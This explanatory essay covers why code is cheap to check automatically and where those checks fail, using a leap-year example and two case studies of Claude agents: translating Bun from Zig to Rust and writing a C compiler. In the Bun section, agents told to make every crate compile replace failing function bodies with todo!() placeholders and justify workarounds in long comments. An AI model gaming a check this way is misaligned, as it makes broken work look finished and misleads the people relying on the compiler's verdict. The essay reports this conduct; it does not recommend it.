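# Why software engineering is easy to check automatically, and where the checks fail

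## What makes a task cheap to check, and what code offers

Software engineering is the work of writing, changing and maintaining computer programs. A machine can do much of the checking, which is not true of most skilled work. After changing a program, a programmer can put it through a compiler, which translates it into runnable form unless it finds certain errors, and can run it against prepared tests. The programmer can also read a list of the lines removed and added and, if the program breaks, study the record of the failure. Once someone has set up the compiler and the tests, they run without an expert. Someone has to read the list of changes and the failure record, but both are far shorter than the whole program.

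Developers use these checks to train language models on programming tasks. They let a model attempt a task, score the attempt automatically and adjust the model toward whatever scored well, a method called reinforcement learning. Most coding benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which people compare models, use the same kind of automatic scoring. A mistake in a check can therefore distort both what a model learns and the score by which outsiders judge it.

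### Solving a task and checking a solution

Checking a solution can take much more or much less time than finding it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by which of the two takes longer. A sudoku may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. Answering a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, can require visiting hundreds of sites, but a direct search is often enough to confirm a proposed answer. Other tasks take about as long to check as to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is one example, because the checker more or less has to add them again. Some tasks take longer to check, as when fact-checking an essay takes longer than writing it. Similarly, someone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a moment, but testing it on a population takes years.

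Wei's list includes two examples of code, one easy to check and one hard. He says a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to write, yet any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Reading someone else's data-processing program closely enough to be sure of it can take as long as writing one. How easy code is to check depends on how much one wants to know about it, and the easy checks are easy partly because they establish less. The layperson sees that pages load and photographs appear, but doesn't learn whether the site leaks passwords or loses one photograph in a million. The reader of the data program wants to know that every output is right.

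Wei then proposes what he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is (objective truth), checking one solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely follows the solution's real quality (low noise), and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them (continuous reward).

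"Law" is too strong a word for this. Wei does not measure any proportion, and his main evidence is that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties and that AI has since solved most of them. But he also remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks on which to see whether AI does worse. The mechanism is still plausible, since learning by trial needs a great many scored trials and a fast automatic check supplies them.

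Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has a shorter list, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Karpathy writes that for an AI system to practise a task extensively, the environment must be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one.

Code meets most of these conditions. A program is a set of files, so a fresh copy undoes whatever the last attempt did to them. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, includes this reset in its definition of a test, as a special input that returns a component to its starting state. A reset can't undo effects outside the computer, such as a sent e-mail, so engineers test those parts of a program against an imitation of the outside service, which may not behave like the real one. Small programs run in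 a fraction of a second and can be tested on many rented machines at once, though a full round of tests for a large project may take minutes or hours.

Continuous reward is a weaker point for code. A single test passes or fails, so the usual substitute is the share of tests passed, which can mislead. A leap-year function that always answers "no" is right for 303 years in every 400, so it would score about 76 percent on years drawn at random. Objective truth and low noise are more troublesome still, and a small example shows why.

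### One function through four checks

In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Microsoft's *Method to determine whether a year is a leap year* lists 1600, 2000 and 2400 as leap years under this rule, and 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100 as years that are not. The rule takes a few lines of Python code, in which the percent sign gives the remainder of a division.

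```python
def is_leap_year(year: int) -> bool:
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The first line declares that the function takes a whole number and returns true or false. Suppose the project also has three tests, which expect False for 2023, True for 2024 and False for 1900.

If the programmer forgets the word "return" on the last line, Python still runs the function without reporting an error. The function returns an empty value for 2024, which most programs would then treat as false. mypy, a type checker for Python, finds the mistake without running the code. It compares the code with the declared types and reports "Missing return statement" with the line number. mypy's *Error codes enabled by default* describes this error as often a sign of a bug. In languages such as Java or Rust, the compiler makes this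 check and produces no program until the programmer fixes the mistake. In either case, the check establishes that the function always returns a value of the declared type, but not that the value is correct.

A different programmer shortens the whole body to `return year % 4 == 0`. The code passes the type checker and the tests for 2023 and 2024. The test for 1900 fails, and the test runner prints the test's name and the result, True instead of False. This output shows exactly what went wrong on one input, but not the cause.

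For the third bug the function is correct and the fault lies in how another part of the program uses it. That part reads the year from a settings file, in which somebody has typed it in quotation marks, so that Python holds a piece of text instead of a number. mypy can catch such confusions when it can see where the text comes from; its documentation opens with a program that tries to add 1 to something a user has typed. But mypy does not look inside data files. The program starts, stops, and leaves a failure trace:

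```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "calendar_page.py", line 12, in build_page
    days = 366 if is_leap_year(settings["year"]) else 365
  File "leap.py", line 2, in is_leap_year
    if year % 400 == 0:
TypeError: not all arguments converted during string formatting
```

The last line of the trace makes sense only to someone who knows that Python also uses the percent sign to fill in text templates. The lines above it are more useful because they show the chain of calls leading back to the settings file. A trace locates the failure, but a person or a program still has to work out the cause.

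The fourth bug arrives as a repair. The old code holds the divide-by-4 version, the 1900 test is failing, and someone submits this patch, in which plus signs mark the added lines:

```diff
 def is_leap_year(year: int) -> bool:
+    if year == 1900:
+        return False
     return year % 4 == 0
```

mypy has nothing to report, all three tests now pass, and nothing crashes. A reader sees the trouble at once. The rule speaks of a class of years and the patch names a single one, so the function will go wrong again in 2100.

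One more version can pass every check: `return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`. It has the right types, passes the three tests and shows no other sign of an error. A reader who remembers the rule as "every fourth year, but not the centuries" will approve it too, but it is wrong for the year 2000. A fourth test, for that year, would catch the error, and so would a reader who knows the full rule, so catching it depends on which tests and which reader the project has.

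Something similar happened to a real product on 31 December 2008, when Microsoft's Zune music players froze. The fault was in a loop in their clock software that turned a count of days since 1980 into a year, which Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout* goes through step by step. The leap-year function that the loop called was correct, as the Python translation in *Leap year and the Zune* (2009) shows. The loop kept running while more than 365 days remained. Each pass subtracted a year's worth of days, but in a leap year it did so only if more than 366 remained. On the last day of 2008 exactly 366 remained, so the loop ran for ever without subtracting anything. The University of Washington now gives students this fault to repair in *Exercise : ZuneBug*. It occurs only on the last day of a leap year, one day in 1,461, so a suite of a hundred randomly chosen dates would miss it about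 93 times out of 100. An endless loop also doesn't crash, so it may not leave an error message.

### Specification, oracle and two kinds of error

A specification is a formal or informal statement of what a program must do, which here is the Gregorian rule. An oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. It can be an expected value, as in the three tests, a second program that gives reference answers, or a person. A false accept occurs when a check passes a wrong solution, as it did with the version that fails in 2000, and a false reject occurs when a check fails a correct one. Many papers use the terms false positive and false negative instead.

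False rejects are more likely than they sound. A tester who is unsure whether 1900 was a leap year might take the expected answer from Excel, which treats it as one. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, Lotus 1-2-3 made that assumption first, and Excel adopted it to use the same date system. The tester's expected value would then be True, and the correct function would fail. But if the customer had wanted a function that reproduces Excel's dates, the same test would be right and the Gregorian function would be wrong. A program is correct only relative to a specification, so Wei's objective truth is available for code only after people have settled which specification they mean.

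Where an oracle gets its answers also matters. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as them, and uses the leap-year function as its running example. It points out that two tests can look identical even though one is based on a written rule and the other on a model's guess. The expected value may also come from running the existing program, in which case the test catches later changes but misses any bug already present. In just over half of the studies, the oracle used no specification.

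Barr and colleagues express the two errors in symbols. *D(a)* means that the oracle accepts behaviour *a*, and *G(a)* means that behaviour *a* is right. An oracle is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, which rules out false accepts, and complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, which rules out false rejects. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. They write that an oracle cannot, in general, be both. They call *G* the ground truth and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. The leap-year rule is one of those cases, so it is a convenient teaching example but easier to check than most software.

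These definitions apply to single behaviours, and a whole program has many. In the example, all three expected values were correct, so the oracle was right for every year tested. The false accept came from a year that nobody tested, and only more tests could have prevented it.

The failure trace also depends on an oracle, but one that nobody has to write. Barr and colleagues call it implicit because a crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is for. They note exceptions, such as software designed to crash other programs.

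### Code beside other kinds of work

Even an imperfect test suite makes code easier to check than most other work. In the table below, the times for the essay and the diet are based on Wei. The other entries, including the whole last column, are rough judgements.

| Work | Who checks | How long it takes | How far checkers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small function with prepared tests | A test runner, and perhaps a programmer who reads the patch | Under a second to run, minutes to read | Repeated runs nearly always give one verdict; people may differ on whether the tests cover the request |
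| An essay | A fact-checker or an editor | Possibly longer than the writing | Well on dates and figures, poorly on the quality of the argument |
| A dietary hypothesis | Researchers who follow many people | Years | Fairly well on what they measured, less on what to advise |
| A consultant's report | The client's managers | Hours to read, months or years until results appear | Poorly, because nobody sees what would have happened without the advice |

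The tasks in the table that are hard to check can still have factual answers. Whether a diet improves health is as much a matter of fact as whether 1900 was a leap year, but researchers can't get the answer quickly or return their subjects to the starting state to try again. The consultant's client has the same problems, and also has only one company on which to try the advice.

### What no check can do

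The checks on code also have a limit that no engineering can remove. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that can be stated in terms of programs. If some programs have a given property of what they compute and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The leap-year function is enough to show why. Suppose that somebody did own a procedure which could tell, for any program at all, whether it computes leap years correctly. Take any other program *p* and any input *i*, and build this:

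```python
def t(year):
    run(p, i)
    return is_leap_year(year)
```

The new function *t* first runs *p* on *i*, discards the result, and then returns the correct answer to the leap-year question. It is a correct leap-year function if *p* stops on *i*, but it never returns an answer if *p* runs forever. Applying the imagined procedure to *t* would therefore reveal whether *p* stops on *i*. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, so the imagined procedure cannot exist. The same construction works for payroll or chess programs. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato have since proved a version of the theorem for tools that analyse and verify programs without running them.

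Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For example, a computer can test the leap-year function on every year from 1 to 9999 in a moment, given a trusted second program to supply the answers and a time limit to catch endless loops. Testing every input quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. A function of two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

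So practical checks either sample or approximate. Tests sample by running the program on some inputs and leaving the rest, such as the year 2000, unexamined. Type checkers approximate by examining the text of the whole program for a simpler property than correctness, and they reject the program when they cannot confirm that property. For example, a programmer could replace the last line of the function with two conditions, one that returns True when `year % 4 == 0` and another that returns False when `year % 4 != 0`. Every whole number meets one of them, but mypy still reports a missing return statement because it does not do the arithmetic. This is a mild false reject, which the programmer can fix by writing the code more plainly.

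### Why prepared tests still make checking cheap

Checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no general method can confirm that an arbitrary program stops. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody knows a fast way to tell whether a large number is the product of exactly two primes. People often take it as obvious that checking is easier than solving, and some cite P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science, as support. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the conjecture holds that some of these problems are not quick to solve. Because NP is defined by easy checking, the conjecture cannot show that checking is easy for problems outside it.

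A customer can reject any program too tangled to follow, or require a proof that a machine can check. The solver then has to deliver both a program and grounds for believing in it, which takes more work than delivering the program alone. Showing that a program is wrong also remains easier than showing that it is right. It takes a moment to confirm that the function fails for the year 2000, but even many passed tests do not prove that it works for every year. Some engineers now go further and say that checking code has become harder than writing it.

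Wei observes that doing some of the work beforehand can make a task easier to check. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition mathematics problem, and tests with ample coverage let anyone grade a programming exercise without reading the code, as on the practice site Leetcode. Someone still has to do this work once, in advance, for each particular task.

How much time tests save depends on how often they are used. Suppose writing the tests takes time *C*, running them on one attempt takes *c*, and judging one attempt by reading takes *r*, with *r* greater than *c*. For *n* attempts, testing takes less time than reading when *C + nc < nr*, that is, when *n > C/(r − c)*. If the tests take two hours to write and two seconds to run, and a careful reading takes ten minutes, the tests save time from the thirteenth attempt on. A programmer fixing one function may never make that many attempts.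 For a training run that makes ten thousand attempts, reading would take about 1,670 hours, while testing would take two hours of writing and under six hours of machine time.

A mistake in the tests also affects every attempt they check. If the test writer left out the year 2000, none of the ten thousand attempts is checked for that year, and training rewards a function that omits the 400-year rule as much as one that includes it.

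## Compilation as a check: the translation of Bun from Zig to Rust

Programmers have to write new tests for each program, but a compiler checks every program in its language against the same built-in rules. In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner relied on both kinds of check when he had AI agents translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. An agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser and installs the packages they need, and users download it over 22 million times a month. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows with one engineer supervising. Most of the figures come from Sumner, who has a stake in them because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and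 makes Claude, the model that did the translation.

Sumner wanted to get rid of memory-management bugs. In Zig, the programmer manages memory by hand. A program requests memory, uses it, and must free it exactly once. If it never frees the memory, that memory stays occupied (a leak). If it reads the memory after freeing it (a use-after-free) or frees it twice (a double free), it may crash or corrupt other data. Bun mixes this memory with JavaScript's own, which a garbage collector frees automatically. The recent bugs that Sumner lists are mostly of these types.

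### What a compiler rejects

A Rust compiler checks a program roughly in stages. It first checks the syntax and stops if a bracket is missing. It then looks up every name, and rejects a call to `is_leep_year` if no function has that name. It also compares types, and rejects a call that passes text to a function that takes a whole number, the mistake that crashed the Python calendar page. Zig's compiler makes these checks too, but Rust's also checks ownership. Every value has one owner at a time, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code may borrow the value, but either many borrowers can read it at once or a single one can change it, and no borrow may outlast the value.

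This program breaks the ownership rule:

```rust
fn main() {
    let years = vec![1900, 2000];
    drop(years);
    println!("{}", years[0]);
}
```

The third line hands the list to `drop`, which frees it, and the fourth line tries to print its first entry. The compiler produces no program, only this report (slightly shortened):

```
error[E0382]: borrow of moved value: `years`
 --> years.rs:4:20
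  |
3 |     drop(years);
  |          ----- value moved here
4 |     println!("{}", years[0]);
  |                    ^^^^^ value borrowed here after move
```

The compiler's error report gives the file, the line and column, the violated rule and the earlier line where the program gave the list away. In Zig or C, the same mistake may surface only as a crash on a user's machine. Bun once had a similar bug. A JavaScript program could reset a compression stream while another thread was still writing to it, and that thread then used freed memory. Zig programmers have tools for finding such faults, but AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) points out that they mostly report faults during testing, while Rust's compiler reports them earlier.

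A program can satisfy all these rules and still compute the wrong thing:

```rust
let (width, height): (u32, u32) = (3, 4);
let area: u32 = width + height;
```

Every value is a whole number, as declared, but the area comes out as 7 instead of 12. A programmer could declare separate types for lengths and areas, and the compiler would then reject the sum of width and height as an area. It would still accept `width * width`, because the product of two lengths has the right type even when it is the wrong area.

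Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, tested type checking on 400 bugs that developers had already fixed in public JavaScript projects. They went back to the code just before each fix and added type declarations by hand. The Flow and TypeScript type checkers of the time each reported an error for about 15 percent of the bugs. These bugs had all survived the projects' own testing and review, so the share among fresh mistakes is probably higher. Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that type errors made up 94 percent of the compilation errors in TypeScript code written by language models, and syntax errors made up the rest. That figure covers only programs that failed to compile, so it does not show how many wrong programs compile. Neither study covers ownership rules like Rust's, since JavaScript frees memory automatically.

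### Sixteen thousand errors as a list of jobs

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a porting guide. Gergely says in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the guide is 600 lines long, and he quotes a rule against using raw pointers just to silence the part of the compiler that enforces borrowing. Agents then went through every field of every data structure and recorded how long its memory had to last, because Rust needs this information and Zig code does not include it.

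After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and two other agents checked every line for mistakes. Sumner had told the agents not to run the compiler at this stage because it was too slow, and he says that "absolutely none of it worked yet."

The Zig version compiled as one unit. For speed, he wanted the Rust version split into about 100 crates, which the Rust compiler handles separately. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, and much of the code did, so the agents first had to move code between crates. The full list of remaining errors, about 16,000, appeared only after that.

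For each crate, the workflow ran `cargo check`, a command that looks for errors without building a program, and saved the errors grouped by file. According to Sumner, it then divided them among 64 agents in 16 teams, spread over four copies of the code. In each team, one agent fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes and one applied the corrections. The agents did not run the compiler again during the round, to avoid disturbing each other. By Gergely's account, the work lasted from midnight until 11:30 a.m., while the human team slept, which works out at more than 20 errors a minute. Each error came with its file and line number, so a simple program could sort and assign all 16,000 without anyone having to understand them first.

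Told to get every crate to compile, the agents replaced the bodies of some of the functions that had errors with placeholders. In Rust, the placeholder `todo!()` fits any declared return type and stops the program only when something calls the function, so the compiler accepts even a program made entirely of placeholders. The agents had also begun to justify workarounds in suspiciously long comments. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

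### From compiling to working

Once `cargo check` reported no errors, the next goal was for Bun to print its own version number. At first the linker, which joins the compiled parts into one file, failed. After the agents fixed that, the program crashed on startup. They worked through the crashes one command at a time until Bun could run its tests.

The Bun team had written those tests in TypeScript, so the same files could run against the Zig version and the Rust version. On Debian Linux, 60,624 tests in 4,174 files made nearly 1.39 million comparisons between a result and an expected value. The Rust version compiled without errors, and the agents had already been repairing it against tests on their own machine, but on the project's test servers 972 files, nearly a quarter, at first had at least one failure. Two days later the number was down to 23, and after another day and a half every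 Linux test passed. Windows took almost a day longer. Sumner merged the translation on 14 May, after all tests had passed on all platforms and he had confirmed by hand that the servers were running them.

He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

### Code the compiler takes on trust

Rust lets a programmer mark a block of code as `unsafe`. The compiler still checks types and ordinary borrows inside the block, but it permits a few operations whose safety it cannot establish. The main ones are following a raw pointer (a bare memory address) and calling functions in C libraries. The programmer must make sure these are correct. Bun needs such blocks because about a fifth of its code is C++ and it embeds several C and C++ libraries. In July 2026, roughly 27,000 of its 780,000 lines of Rust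 were inside unsafe blocks, which Sumner rounds to 4 percent. Single-line blocks made up 78 percent of the total number of unsafe blocks.

Piirainen, a long-time user, complains in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the number of unsafe blocks suggests the rewrite did not deliver memory safety, its stated purpose. That seems too harsh, because Zig's compiler had checked ownership in none of the old code. But the 4 percent of lines that are unsafe can cause far more than 4 percent of the problems. Random Chaos describes a bug report against the unfinished translation about a type named PathString, which stores the address of some text. A caller could create a PathString, free the text, and then request the contents, and would receive a reference to freed memory without having written `unsafe` anywhere. An unsafe block inside PathString had turned the raw address into an ordinary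 reference without specifying that the reference must not outlive the text, so the compiler could not catch this error in any safe code that used PathString.

The reporter demonstrated the fault with Miri, a tool that runs Rust code step by step and looks for undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose result the language does not define. According to Rust's documentation, code is definitely unsound if Miri finds undefined behaviour in it, but a run that finds none rules it out only for the inputs and order of events in that run, much like a passed test.

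Translation could even create the kind of bug it was supposed to remove. In a case Sumner describes, Bun handed a data structure to libuv, a C library, and called the library to close it. Libuv closes the structure a moment later and needs the memory until then. But Rust frees a value as soon as its owner goes out of scope, so it would have freed the memory before libuv had finished with it, and a later step would have freed it again. The code compiled because the compiler cannot check what a C library does with a pointer. A reviewing agent that was given only the list of changes caught the bug before the merge.

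### Faults that passed every check

Other faults stayed in. By July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, that is, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages and means something different. The clearest example, in simplified form:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected)           Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)   Rust
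```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. The Zig line always runs, but the Rust compiler removes everything inside `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive, including the step that adds the file. As a result, reloading edited pages broke for some users but worked in the developers' debug builds.

Another regression came from a wrong number, which the compiler accepted because it had the right type. Bun stores long file names in blocks of 2,048 entries, but the translation used a placeholder of 64, with a comment saying that the real value would be added later. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which real projects exceeded. It also exposed an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust did help here, because the program stopped with an error where the old Linux and macOS versions would have written past the end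 of the block.

The count of 19 is a minimum and dates from before the general release, although Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had contained the new version since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. This is good evidence that the translation works for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, and weaker evidence for the rest. A changelog for the week of the merge, *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists fixes for 36 reachable security problems, without separating old from new. Version 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August, about six weeks after the date Sumner had first announced.

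Bugs have continued to appear since, though the translation did not necessarily cause them. Bun's notes on version 1.4.2 describe a bug introduced in 1.4.1, in the part of Bun that rewrites users' JavaScript into a compact form. The bug could give two variables the same name, and the resulting code sometimes failed to load and sometimes ran but computed wrong values.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argues that a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code can't be trusted to check a million lines of new code that nobody reviewed. Kelley created Zig, so he has a stake as well. Agents did review the new code, and Sumner read portions of it himself, but no person read it all. Kelley is right about any behaviour that the tests don't exercise, which is where the 19 regressions got through. His argument is weaker for the memory bugs that motivated the rewrite,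 because the compiler rejects many of them in safe Rust without any test. Sumner also writes that the team fuzzed the Zig version around the clock, feeding it generated inputs to provoke crashes, but Kelley says the team told him that it did no fuzzing.

Nobody knows how much of the improvement is due to Rust. Piirainen and AkitaOnRails suggest that the team could have restructured the Zig code instead, but no one has tried that with the same agents and money. In a partial comparison from Sumner, after bundling a 60-module project 2,000 times in one process, the last Zig version held 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version held 609 MB. The team had earlier attempted the same fix in Zig but had not merged it, because without automatic cleanup they were less sure it was right.

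### The old program as the specification

A program rewritten in a new language is unusually easy to check automatically, because the old program's behavior defines what the new one should do. One of the regressions involved text in an encoding that uses two bytes per unit. If a file held an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last one and the Rust version crashed. The team restored the Zig version's behavior without having to debate how to treat the extra byte. Engineers can also run both versions on any input and compare the outputs, even where no test exists.

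But tests based on an old program can require its accidental behavior as well as its intended behavior. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the old parser ran out of a certain kind of memory at that depth. The Rust version used less of that memory, read the whole file and failed the test. This was a false reject, and either the test or the parser had to change before the suite could pass. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports an accusation from critics that the team altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement that nobody skipped or deleted a test does not rule this out, but altering a test could be legitimate in a case like this one.

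Someone else's program can also serve as the specification. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announces a TypeScript type checker, translated from Microsoft's typescript-go, that passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests. Bun as a whole aims to replace Node.js, the older program for running JavaScript, but it does less well on Node's tests than on its own. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bun passes 403 of Node's 415 tests for its web-protocol module, but only 28 of 81 for its test runner.

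A new feature often has no such predecessor, so somebody has to think of each case it should handle, or run into it. For example, the team added Bun.Image, which resizes and converts pictures, after version 1.3.0. Until version 1.4.2, it failed on JPEG files in CMYK, the colour format printers use.

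## Failure traces: building a C compiler with agents

The Bun team could check its translation against the program it was replacing. A program written from scratch has no earlier version, but another program may already do the same job. Nicholas Carlini describes such a case in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026. He had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler, with the goal of compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. GCC, a long-established free compiler, can already compile the kernel, so the agents could compare their results with GCC's.

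Each agent worked inside its own container, an isolated copy of a computer system. It claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, worked on the task and merged its changes with those of the other agents. A loop then started a new session with no memory of the last one. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. Carlini calls this a fraction of what writing the compiler himself would have cost.

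Carlini reports that the compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests, and it compiles the databases PostgreSQL and Redis and the game Doom. Carlini works for Anthropic, as Sumner does, but he published the code, and Chris Lattner, who created the C compiler Clang, has reviewed it. Willison (2026) writes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed.

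Carlini also lists shortcomings. The compiler fails on some projects, and even with all its optimisations on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with all of them off. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, still had bugs, so he used GCC's for the demonstration video. On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code to start, which must fit into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60, so GCC compiles that piece instead. The kernel can therefore start up even though the new compiler didn't build all of it. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

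### What a failing program leaves behind

A failure trace can contain several kinds of record. The exit code is a number the program returns when it ends, and by convention zero means success. A failed assertion is a condition a programmer wrote into the code that turned out to be false. A stack trace, like the one from the calendar program, is the chain of calls still active when the program stopped. A log holds the messages the program wrote as it ran.

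The stack trace below comes from a bug report for Eclipse, a programming tool written in Java. *Do Stack Traces Help Developers Fix Bugs?* (Schröter, Bettenburg and Premraj, 2010) uses it as an example. This version shortens the names and adds notes on the right.

```
IllegalArgumentException                        kind of error
  at Assert.isLegal(Assert.java:58)             where the program stopped
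  at ImplicitJobs.end(ImplicitJobs.java:114)    called isLegal
  at JobManager.endRule(JobManager.java:487)    called end
  at StringPoolJob.run(StringPoolJob.java:95)   called endRule
  at Worker.run(Worker.java:76)                 called run
```

The program stopped in `isLegal`, which only reports an error when its caller passes it a false condition. That condition is on line 114 of `ImplicitJobs.java`. Even that line may be correct, because the wrong data may have come from an earlier step that had already finished and so isn't in the stack trace.

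An agent reads such records as text and can take in only a limited amount at once. Carlini therefore made the test program print a few lines at most and write everything else to a file. He wanted each error on one line, with the word ERROR and the reason together, so that an ordinary text search would find it. A line in that style might be:

```
ERROR shift_07: expected exit code 0, got 134 (program aborted)
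```

A passing test run gives an agent much less information than a failing one. The repair agent in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) receives an assertion message or a stack trace when a test fails, but only "All tests passed" when the tests pass. Fuzzing provides more information than either result. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that a crash found by fuzzing comes with the input that caused it, so an engineer can start by reproducing the failure.

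Traces are less helpful when a compiler translates a file wrongly without crashing, because the error appears only when someone runs the compiled program. In the `shift_07` example, this is not serious, since the test program is small and the compiler must have mistranslated something in it. But when a whole kernel crashes, the trace may lead to a correct line of kernel code, and the bad translation could be in any of thousands of files.

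### One faulty file among 1,024

While many separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. Once the pass rate reached 99 percent, each agent took a different small open-source project. But the kernel is a single program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this by mixing the two compilers. A C compiler translates each file separately, so GCC can compile some of the kernel's files and the new compiler the rest. A kernel compiled entirely with GCC works, so if a mixed kernel fails, the cause is normally in the files from the new compiler. Compiling some of those files with GCC instead narrows it down.

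The simplest way to do this is bisection, which halves the number of suspect files with every build. Suppose a kernel has 1,024 files and the new compiler mistranslates only file 700. In each build, the new compiler compiles the files listed in the second column, and GCC compiles the rest.

| Build | Files from the new compiler | Does the kernel start? | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
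| 2 | 513–768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

Ten builds are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Trying the files one at a time could take 1,023 builds. Even a million files would need only 20 builds. A short program can run the search.

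When many files are faulty, it helps to start by giving the new compiler a small random selection. Carlini's test program did this and compiled most of the kernel with GCC. Suppose that 20 of the 1,024 files are faulty. If the new compiler gets a random half of the files, the chance that it gets no faulty ones is below one in a million. Every agent's kernel therefore fails, typically for about ten reasons at once. If the new compiler gets only 51 random files, one of them is faulty on average, so different agents will mostly get different faulty files and can work on separate bugs.

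Simple bisection fails when a bug depends on two files together. Suppose a function in file 200 returns a one-byte value to a function in file 700 in an eight-byte storage slot. One of the functions has to clear the seven unused bytes. Suppose also that code compiled by GCC clears them both when it returns a value and when it receives one, while code from the new compiler does neither. The kernel then fails only if both files are compiled with the new compiler. No build in the search above would meet that condition, so every build would start, and the search would end at file 1,024, which has nothing wrong with it.

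Delta debugging, a refinement of bisection, finds pairs of files that fail only together. Suppose files 1–512 work when only they come from the new compiler, and so do files 513–1,024, but the two halves fail together. Each half must then contain part of the cause. The engineer keeps the whole second half on the new compiler and bisects the first half, which leads to file 200 in nine builds. The engineer then keeps only file 200 from the first half on the new compiler and bisects the second half, which leads to file 700 in nine more builds. With the two builds that tested the halves, the search takes 20 builds, although there are 523,776 possible pairs. Carlini reports that his project needed delta debugging for such pairs even after the mixed builds had dealt with the files that failed alone.

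Both methods depend on a failure that repeats. If a search needs ten answers, and each is independently right 95 percent of the time, it finds the right file only about 60 percent of the time. Running every build three times and taking the majority result raises this to about 93 percent, but takes three times as many builds. Tests that pass or fail at random on unchanged code cause the same problem. Carlini made the quick version of his tests repeatable for each agent. It ran a random 1 or 10 percent of the tests, but each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether something had newly broken. Different agents got different samples, so together they still covered all the tests.

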